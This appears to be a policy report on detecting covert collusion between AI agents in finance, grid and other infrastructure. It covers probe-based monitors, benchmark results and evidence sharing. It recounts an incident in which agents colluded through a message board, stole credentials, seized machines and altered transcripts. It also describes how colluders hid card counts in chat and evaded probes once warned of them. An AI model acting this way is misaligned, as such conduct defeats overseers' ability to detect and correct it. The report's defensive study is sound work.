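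Another OpenAI system, auto-review, checks actions in the coding product Codex. A second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI later tested auto-review on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. An operator could use a similar check even if its supplier kept the model's reasoning private.

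These results benefit from hindsight because OpenAI improved its reviews after it knew what to look for. Its report also gives no false-positive rate for either system. Alerts help only if people act on them, and on 27 June OpenAI's responders knew about the message board but let the test continue.

Reading so much text is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation, including its experiments, used about $400,000 of API credits. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. A developer may well raise the same objection if a bank or grid company asks for raw reasoning.

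A more serious limit is that training can teach models to leave things out of their written reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising a model for what it writes there can lead it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would then think the model had improved. Rose and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such monitoring is fragile. OpenAI plans to use more reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour during training, which could have the same effect if the reward models score the reasoning. Operators should ask their suppliers whether training scored a model's reasoning, because they would struggle to detect this concealment from the reasoning alone.

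### Combining the scores of several agents

A probe might still detect something in an agent that writes nothing suspicious. Rose and colleagues, in a paper first released in April 2026 and since revised, propose a framework called HELIOS that gives each agent its own probe score and then asks whether any group of agents is colluding. The version they tested most works as follows:

1. Record each agent's activations at the last word or word fragment of its public message, using layers in the middle of the model.
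2. Train a classifier on examples of colluding and honest agents. Its weights define a direction, **d**, along which the activations of the two groups differ most clearly.
3. Score a new agent by how far its rescaled activations, **z**, lie along that direction: *s* = **z** · **d**.
4. Combine the scores of all the agents into one number, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

There are several reasonable ways to combine the scores. "Peak suspicion" takes the highest score. "Deception split", used when two of four agents may be colluding, subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two. Suppose one group scores 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0, and another scores 2.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0. The second group is more suspicious by peak suspicion (2.6 against 2.0), but the first is more suspicious by deception split (1.8 against 1.4).

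Each rule has a justification in terms of likelihood ratios, which sequential testing also uses. The investigator calculates the ratio for every possible group of colluders and keeps the largest. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, but 40 agents can form over a trillion. The investigator does not have to check them all, because for any given number of colluders the most suspicious group consists of the highest-scoring agents. If *k* of *n* agents collude, and the scores are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the largest ratio Λ is given by

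ln Λ = *k*(*n* − *k*)*D*² / (2*n*σ²),

where *D* is the average score of the top *k* agents minus the average of the rest. With two colluders among four agents, this becomes *D*²/(2σ²), so it ranks groups exactly as deception split does. When the investigator does not know *k*, 40 agents require only 38 calculations, one for each group size from 2 to 39. Peak suspicion follows from a different assumption, that collusion raises only one agent's score.

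A uniformly most powerful test would detect every kind of collusion at least as often as any other test with the same false-positive rate. Nobody has found one for an unknown group of colluders, and Rose and colleagues doubt that one exists. If two agents collude rarely but produce a strong signal each time, the highest score so far is the best evidence, because averaging would dilute it. If they collude constantly with a faint signal, the average works better because no single score stands out. An investigator who doesn't know which pattern to expect has no rule that is best for both.

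HELIOS defines collusion as harmful action after direct or indirect communication, which excludes purely tacit coordination. The framework also includes sequential testing, which Rose and colleagues have not yet tried on real scores.

### NARCBench and its results

To test these methods, Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench. Its training set has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, including finance, cybersecurity and the military. In each, a committee of four agents discusses a choice in public for three rounds and then votes. Each scenario runs once with four honest agents and once with two of the four secretly instructed to push the worse option and given a private channel for planning. The researchers kept 36 of the 50 collusion runs, dropping those in which the two agents did not both vote for their target or showed no sign of coordinating.

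The probes were then tested on two new kinds of task without further training. The benchmark's Transfer part has 72 runs of tasks such as reviewing code, recommending shares and writing news. The Stego part has 20 blackjack games, each played with and without collusion. When colluding, one player counts cards and hides the count in casual conversation, and a partner adjusts its bets. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the count was low.

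The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst of five ways to combine the evidence. Two of the five use the activations themselves rather than only the scores.

| Model running the agents | Stego, best | Stego, worst | Transfer, best | Transfer, worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
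| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The best method varied by model and task. Measuring how similar the four agents' activations were worked best for GPT-OSS-20B but was the worst method on Transfer for the other three models. An operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work best, so the "best" columns overstate the performance it should expect.

Rose and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the blackjack conversations. It caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs after seeing examples from the committee task, which the probes were trained on, and all 20 after seeing examples of hidden signals in blackjack, with no false alarms in either case. The probes' advantage is that they did well without blackjack examples. A defender who already knows what kind of signal to expect may do just as well with a strong model that reads the messages.

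Detection was weaker at the low false-positive rates an operator would need. With Llama, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion in Transfer at a false-positive rate of 1%. This figure is uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.8%. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. For Qwen, the best AUROC on Transfer fell from 0.88 when two of four agents colluded to 0.64 when two of eight did, though detection in the blackjack games stayed almost perfect.

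### Collusion without an instruction

All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues therefore tried their probes on an experiment designed by Xinrui Shi and colleagues, in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A fault limited the length of their messages, so neither could send enough for the other to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. An AI judge found written reasoning about collusion in only two of those rounds.

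The best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing. Some of the 229 approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, so it is unclear how much collusion there was to detect.

Rose and colleagues also recreated the OpenAI message board with groups of four agents. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution for others. Deception split did best, with an AUROC of 0.74, although it had been no better than guessing in the approval experiment. With only four positive cases, this is weak evidence for preferring one method over another. The probe also came from a different model with more activations per layer, so the researchers had to drop the extra ones, and there is no reason to expect the remaining activations to correspond between the two models.

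*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) offers a convincing explanation for the partial transfer. In the usual tests, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe can succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 simulated committee discussions and added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it. A probe built using Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

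Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe with refusers among the innocent examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model processed, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop. The drop was also smaller with two other models and in a code-review task, where the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80. Still, most of the signal seems to come from the instruction.

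Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that looks for agents whose internal state differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that refused to collude and 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly in private. These false alarms would cause trouble in infrastructure, where agents often have confidential instructions for good reasons. A trading agent and a grid agent that coordinate under a legitimate contract could set off such a detector every day.

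A probe that recognises instructions could still help someone who cannot see them, for example when an intruder has slipped a command into an agent's input. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, with no instruction in any prompt. Their probe distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe could help an operator check a fine-tuned model from a supplier, although at its usual threshold it also flagged between 21% and 28% of the innocent runs. The result may not hold for goals that arise in other ways, because the model was trained on replies from agents instructed to collude.

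Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations also reveal an agent's decision by giving agents identical instructions and letting them choose whether to collude. In new scenarios, a probe trained on these choices separated agents that chose to collude from those that refused, with an AUROC of 0.98. When a version of the probe monitored whole committees, however, it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, and more training examples did not help. Investigators therefore cannot treat a high probe score as proof that an agent decided to collude.

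Ordinary text can sometimes reveal more than activations. On records released by Shi and colleagues, in which agents discussed their collusion openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89. In Mohsin and Rahman's own committees, by contrast, there were no public arguments from colluders for the target option before the vote in 57% of attempts. Monitors should use both text and activations where they can.

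### Agents that know about the probe

*You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* (Das, Ponde and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding, mentioned earlier, that probes from NARCBench can still rank colluders who know about the monitoring above honest agents, yet miss many of them at a fixed threshold. Both results can hold at once. Suppose colluders score 3.4, honest agents score 1.0, and the alarm threshold is 3.0. If a warning about the monitoring lowers every score by 0.6, colluders still score higher than honest agents, so the AUROC does not change, but they now score 2.8 and no longer trigger the alarm.

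Mohsin and Rahman observed such a shift. Their probe normally caught 87% of attempts, but it caught 71% when agents knew that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, and 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms fell almost to zero at the same time, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Rose and colleagues found smaller effects in their test with Qwen. For example, the AUROC of deception split, averaged over the new tasks, fell from 0.89 to 0.82.

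To reset the threshold, an operator needs fresh records of agents that have received the same warning and are known to be innocent. It should also collect new records and reset the threshold for every new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee discussions and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. These experiments provide little evidence about agents that have learned to evade a probe through training, which would be a harder test than agents following an instruction.

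### Who could look inside agents in two sectors

Probes require access to each model while it runs, or the ability to replay its inputs on the same weights. The main possibilities are as follows:

| Arrangement | What the monitor can examine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A developer monitors its own research agents | Their reasoning and actions, and activations if it records them | Exists; OpenAI monitors reasoning and actions |
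| An operator uses a model through a developer's interface | Its agent's messages and actions, but no activations | Exists |
| An operator runs downloaded weights | Everything about its own agent, including activations | Technically possible now |
| A developer compares agents it hosts for several sectors | Activations on both sides | Proposal |
| Two developers combine their probe scores | Scores from both sides | Proposal |

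Rose and colleagues point out that developers can run probes on closed models even though their customers cannot. If a bank and a grid company both use one developer's hosted model, that developer is better placed than either of them to examine both agents. It could keep a score for each message without keeping the message, which would protect some of the customers' secrets. After an alarm, though, someone would have to read the messages to find out what the agents were doing.

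The developer would also need permission. A bank's contract may forbid the developer from inspecting the bank's data or using it for anything except providing the service. A defence ministry may run the model on a classified network that the developer's staff cannot reach, and may refuse to release even a score, since a sudden rise could reveal an ongoing operation. Operators in less secretive sectors could agree to probes in their contracts, with limits on what the developer keeps and who may see it.

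A developer also has a conflict of interest, because a confirmed case would show that its own model had misbehaved while working for two customers. An outside evaluator could help if it had the right to publish its findings. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a partial precedent, since OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts but kept the right to remove non-public information from their report.

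If the bank and the grid company use different developers, neither developer can examine both agents. They would have to share scores, but raw scores from different models are not comparable. Each developer could instead report how many standard deviations a score lies above that agent's normal level. Suppose the trading agent is 3.1 standard deviations above normal and the grid agent is 2.8 above at the same moment. If the scores are normally distributed and independent, chance would produce two scores at least this high together about once in 400,000 messages.

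The two agents' probe scores might not be independent. For example, a storm could lead both companies to give their agents confidential emergency instructions, and both probes might respond to those instructions. Even two accurate scores would not show that the agents were working together, because each agent could be hiding something unrelated. Investigators would still need to find dependence between the agents' activity logs, or a message that changed what one of the agents did.

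## Sharing evidence across organisations and responding to an alarm

To find that dependence, investigators need records from both companies, and usually from several other organisations that each see a different part of what the agents do.

| Organisation | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agent's instructions, inputs, notes and actions | The other company's records |
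| Developer | Requests to the models it hosts, and how it trained them | Agents on downloaded weights; the effects of an agent's actions |
| Cloud provider | Logins, computing load and connections between machines | The reasons for an agent's actions |
| Telecoms carrier | Which addresses exchange data, when and how much | The content of encrypted messages |
| Sector regulator or market operator | Bids, orders and outage reports from a whole sector | Records from other sectors |
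| Security agency | Reports of attacks in many sectors, and secret intelligence | Routine records from companies that have reported nothing |

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a similar problem with cyberattacks, where an attacker can split a job between several models so that each developer sees only harmless-looking requests. In an experiment they cite, two models produced malicious code 43% of the time when they shared the work, compared with 3% when they worked separately.

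### Existing bodies for sharing information

Many infrastructure sectors have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where companies exchange warnings about attacks. A bank that finds malicious software can describe it to the financial ISAC, which has members in more than 70 countries, so that other banks can look for it. The North American electricity ISAC runs a programme called CRISP, in which participating utilities install a device that sends raw network data to a central team of analysts almost immediately. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the programme covers about 70% of the market.

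CRISP is a useful precedent because it persuaded many companies to share sensitive records continuously. But its analysts look for attacks on utilities. Network data may show that a grid company's agent contacted a website, but not why the agent cut the reserve. If an agent signalled through the power price, the network data would show nothing unusual.

Some bodies work across sectors. CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about threats to AI systems. According to CISA's announcement, it is voluntary and open to AI providers, developers and adopters. A company could use it to report an agent that had broken into a server, but it is less clear that anyone would report two agents that had taken only authorised actions. AI developers also share security information through the Frontier Model Forum, but its membership rules exclude cloud platforms and other infrastructure providers.

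### Four proposals for detecting hostile agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose several ways to detect agents that attackers use to break into networks. Four of these methods could also help detect covert coordination, although that was not their original purpose.

An agent identifier is a permanent, cryptographically signed credential that an agent presents to every service it uses. It comes with information about the agent's operator, model and permissions, and a registry confirms that it is still valid. In the report's invented example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then starts requesting the patient's old records. The insurer sees that the agent has no permission for this, blocks it, warns the health sector's ISAC and contacts the hospital. The hospital discovers that a malicious prompt hijacked its agent.

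Identifiers may work better against covert coordination than against attackers, because a bank's agent works openly under the bank's name, whereas an attacker can run a model privately without an identifier. If every service recorded identifiers, investigators could tell which agent wrote a note and which agents read it. This was difficult at OpenAI because so many agents shared a login. But identifiers would not show why an agent acted, and an agent that uses an ordinary web browser may look like a person. Developers have also produced dozens of incompatible formats, some of which identify only the organisation behind an agent.

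Identifiers could also help agents find each other. An agent's identifier shows any other agent that can read it which company the first agent works for and whether both run on the same model. Services should therefore pass identifiers to their security staff and keep them out of the text that agents read.

The second proposal is to set up decoys, or honeypots. A decoy might be a fake server or a file of fake passwords that nobody needs for legitimate work, so any agent that touches it deserves investigation. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built a decoy server that tests whether a visitor is an AI agent. By early 2026 the server had recorded over 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible agents, three of which passed both tests.

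To look for coordination, an operator could create a writable folder that no agent's task requires. The folder should start empty, because in the wiki experiment described earlier, traces of other agents led more agents to post. It should also show each agent only that agent's own notes, or the folder will become a way for agents to communicate. An agent may still write there for an innocent reason, such as saving its own work, and agents that coordinate through market prices would have no reason to use the folder.

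A common alert format would make warnings easier to use. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that developers' reports on misuse often omit the model's version, use undefined terms and appear long after the event. They want alerts to describe behaviour and tools in detail, since agents can easily change an address or a file name. An alert about coordination would also need details such as the shared resource, the times of both agents' actions measured on one clock, each model's lineage and the innocent explanations that investigators have tested.

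A general incident database can't replace sharing evidence between organisations. The OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* has an AI-generated summary of the OpenAI incident and labels for the type of harm and the industries affected, but no times, addresses or account names that another company could compare with its logs.

The most ambitious proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which AI developers and cloud companies around the world would pool their data. It would look for patterns no member could see alone, send warnings and coordinate the response. Its model is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight fraud. That exchange grew from 40 million signals to over 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them.

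Fraud signals are often easy to compare, such as web addresses, but evidence of coordination could be a slight dependence between ordinary bids and ordinary reserve cuts. To find it, the exchange would need records from banks and grid companies, but the proposal treats sector bodies as partners that supply indicators, not as members. Comparing all the agents would also produce many false alarms, so the exchange should begin with pairs already identified from the companies' maps of links.

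### What has happened since

The closest official counterpart to the exchange is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security plans to establish, according to ExecutiveGov. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for the centre to share AI security information across infrastructure sectors. In February 2026 a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Mittelsteadt and colleagues think the centre could become the basis for their exchange, but they worry that companies would hesitate to give chat logs to a government body and that a national centre would have too limited a view.

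CISA has created ANCHOR-CI, an advisory framework with four types of council, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. These councils might help companies agree on rules for sharing evidence, though someone else would have to collect and analyse it. In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for US state and local governments. The pilot explores how AI can help defenders, which is a different task from checking whether agents are coordinating.

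Individual organisations can adopt some of the proposals without waiting for a new institution. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began adding "deception-based tripwires", a form of decoy, to its research systems. Operators can also give each agent its own identity, as the Australian-led guidance on agentic AI recommends. Neither step would let a bank compare its records with a grid company's.

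### Why companies hold back

Two power companies that swap their bidding plans to check whether their agents are colluding might themselves be accused of collusion under competition law. They can reduce this risk by sending the records to a regulator or an independent analyst who tells neither company what the other planned. Waiting to share the records until the bids are no longer commercially useful also helps, but it delays detection.

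Privacy law is another obstacle because an agent's logs may contain customers' messages or payments. The EU's data protection rules require companies to keep no more personal data than they need, but investigators may want months of detailed records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that the main US law on sharing cyber threat information, passed in 2015, has an uncertain future. Companies may hesitate to share records if they could be sued for it, especially records of ordinary bids rather than an attack.

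Defence ministries face stricter limits on sharing because even the existence of an agent may be secret. A ministry could instead receive other organisations' records and compare them with its own on its classified network. If it found signs of coordination, it could warn a company to close a particular link without saying why, but the company would have to trust a result it could not check.

### Comparing records without revealing them

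Secure multi-party computation lets organisations calculate a result together while keeping their own data hidden. Suppose a bank, a grid company and a telecoms carrier want to know how many alerts their agents caused in total, but none will reveal its own number. Each company splits its number into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. They keep only the last two digits of every sum, so the bank can split 7 into 61, 88 and 58, which add up to 207.

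| Company | Alerts (hidden) | Part held by the bank | Part held by the grid company | Part held by the carrier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank | 7 | 61 | 88 | 58 |
| Grid company | 5 | 23 | 40 | 42 |
| Carrier | 1 | 95 | 17 | 89 |
| Sum, last two digits | 13 | 79 | 45 | 89 |

Each company announces only the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 213, so the total is 13. The bank now knows that the other two companies had six alerts between them, but not how many each had. If only two companies took part, each could work out the other's number from the total. A bank and a grid company should therefore reveal only whether a result passes an agreed threshold.

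A dependence test is harder because it needs the number of occasions on which both agents acted. The companies can't work this out by analysing their own logs separately and sharing summaries. If two agents each act on 18% of days, the summaries would look the same whether they acted on the same days or on entirely different ones. To count the shared occasions, the companies have to multiply hidden values as well as add them, which takes more computing and more messages. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, is another option.

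Exact identifiers are easier to compare. Private set intersection reveals only the entries on both companies' lists. It could have matched the stolen credentials and hostname that connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's. Scrambling each entry with a public formula is less safe. The older internet addressing system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can scramble all of them and see which ones match.

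None of these methods can verify that a company has entered truthful data. They also hide the details that might reveal an innocent explanation, such as a software update that both companies installed on the same night. They are best for screening many pairs of agents, if the companies have agreed beforehand who may open the records of a suspicious pair.

### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to harm such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Coordination between two agents would probably not qualify if it was caught before it did any damage. The law may also not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals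 could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that attack.

Operators have separate duties under EU cybersecurity law. The NIS2 directive gives energy and telecoms companies 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Banks follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. Both laws focus on disruption and on damage to data or services, so they may not cover coordination through ordinary bids.

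CIRCIA, a general US reporting law for critical infrastructure passed in 2022, will require companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours once final regulations take effect. The administration delayed these regulations until May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Some sectors also have their own deadlines. Banks have 36 hours to notify their federal regulator of a serious computer incident, operators of the high-voltage grid have one hour to report a confirmed attack on their more important systems, and defence contractors have 72 hours.

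California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the problem. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Agents could coordinate without meeting those conditions. Even if they did meet them, the developer may not know about it if a bank and a grid company run the model on their own machines.

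### After an alarm

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. Unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs will be one of the triggers. The plan will state which teams must take part and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify others or approve a restart. Two companies would need to agree on the same points before an alarm, because neither can order the other to stop its agent. They could then follow these steps:

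1. Copy the evidence to a place that the agents can neither read nor change.
2. Check for a common cause, a human attacker and a malicious instruction that spreads between agents.
3. Replay the suspicious decisions in a simulation.
4. Restrict the links between the agents while keeping both services running.
5. Stop an agent if the restrictions fail, or immediately if it is causing harm.

The evidence should include both agents' inputs, notes, instructions and actions, the exact model versions and the contents of anything the agents share. Investigators should copy all of this before they delete or repair anything. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took its compromised repository offline, preserved the storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the copy of the later message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the machines that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely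 that agents altered the board significantly but cannot rule it out. Hourly automatic copies would have left much less doubt.

Investigators should also discuss the case somewhere the agents cannot read. On the German wiki, agents worked out how a moderator was deleting their pages, then adapted.

The possible explanations leave different traces and need different remedies:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | First remedy |
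|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Unconnected systems with the same data, update or model changed at the same time | Correct the data or replace one model |
| Human attacker | A login or command that neither company can explain | Remove the attacker and change the credentials |
| Spreading instruction | The same text reached each agent shortly before its behaviour changed | Delete every copy before restarting any agent |
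| Covert coordination | In a replay, changing one agent's message or action changes what the other does | Restrict the link between them |

A spreading instruction is text that tells an agent to do something and to pass the text on, much as a computer worm copies itself. Agents that obey one depend on each other, so investigators using a statistical test can mistake this dependence for coordination that the agents began themselves. To check, investigators can remove the text from the recorded inputs and rerun the replay. If the suspicious behaviour disappears, they should trace the text back to the first agent that received it.

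Login records can also mislead. Agents may steal credentials just as people do, so an unexplained login is evidence of an intruder but does not show that the intruder is human. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

Restricting links first keeps essential services running and provides another test. If the trading agent stops anticipating reserve cuts once it can no longer read the grid company's bulletin, the bulletin was probably part of the channel. But honest agents also use the bulletin, so investigators should check whether the change is larger than the loss of ordinary information would explain.

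The July incident is the main argument against restricting agents' communication instead of stopping them. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed its tests, but agents were exchanging messages again a day later. An operator should immediately stop an agent that has stolen credentials or gained administrator rights, because it may be able to undo a restriction. If an agent has only made suspicious but authorised decisions, restricting its links and requiring human approval is usually the better first step.

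### Withdrawing a model without causing an outage

If the trading and grid agents run on the same hosted model, the developer can stop both with a single decision. But that would also stop every other agent on the model, including those at companies unconnected to the alarm. Stopping them all at once could cause the kind of simultaneous failures the shutdown was meant to prevent.

Staff might not be able to take over the agents' work quickly enough. If a person needed five minutes for each of the 500-odd maintenance requests that California's grid agents analyse every night, the work would take almost 42 hours, or a seven-hour shift for six people. The sectors also depend on each other. While grid staff were working by hand, batteries might stop bidding into the evening market, and a telecoms carrier that had lost its own agents might be slow to repair the lines that carry the grid's measurements.

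Switching to another model would help only if that model had enough spare capacity. Suppose the withdrawn model ran 60% of all infrastructure agents, and its main competitor could take on another 10% of the total. Five out of six displaced agents would have no replacement. The rest would all run on the competitor's model, so the sectors would still share a single model.

Operators therefore need a fallback that does not depend on the same developer or cloud service. For simple tasks, this could be ordinary software with fixed rules. More complex tasks may need an unrelated model that the operator has already installed and tested, or enough trained staff to maintain a basic service. An earlier version of the same model can replace a faulty update, but it may also coordinate with other systems. Operators should practise switching to the fallback and measure how long they can keep the service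 running on it.

Stopping one agent is often enough, since coordination takes at least two. In the opening example, the trading agent is the obvious choice. A human trader would have to take over its open orders and the company might lose money, but the grid would keep its scheduling system, with a person approving each reserve cut. If the developer has to withdraw the model everywhere, it should start with agents that control nothing urgent and give the operators of the others time to hand over control.

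OpenAI's experience is little guide to how hard this would be. It stopped all use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July, but only a small number of its own staff had used that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, remained publicly available. OpenAI has been more careful about restarting, and approves each use of a withdrawn model separately. Companies should also clear old notes from shared resources before a replacement starts work, or the new agent may continue what the old one was doing.

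### How much work an investigation takes

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows how much work can follow the first response. OpenAI invited them for two days, but they spent six days on site over three visits. They began with about 285 transcripts, found that selection too narrow, and went on to examine about 1,300. Many were millions of tokens long, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

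Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third failed to make clear that an action it described was malicious. Because Sol had also taken part in the attack, the researchers could not rule out that it was misleading them. They noticed no lies but doubted they would have caught any. Investigators of a future case should have an unrelated model check at least a sample of the work. They should also arrange access in advance, since Sol's cybersecurity filters initially hindered the analysis.

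Some of the checks did not rely on the agents' judgement. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript where an agent wrote each one. They used the results to estimate that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the researchers reconstructed the times and compared them with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In a case involving two companies, investigators would need to repeat such checks on both companies' records.

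The automated search found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, but it missed some cases. OpenAI reports that the logs its monitors see were unaffected, but investigators should still compare an agent's transcript with records held elsewhere, such as the log of the service it contacted.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the company had responded. OpenAI's own report covers some of this, but *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises it for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to search training data and access to the models, and that it accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months.

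Giving investigators access to a model may conflict with containing it. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main research model. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not run the model to replay any of its decisions. A developer that withdraws a model after an alarm should keep a copy that investigators can run on an isolated machine.
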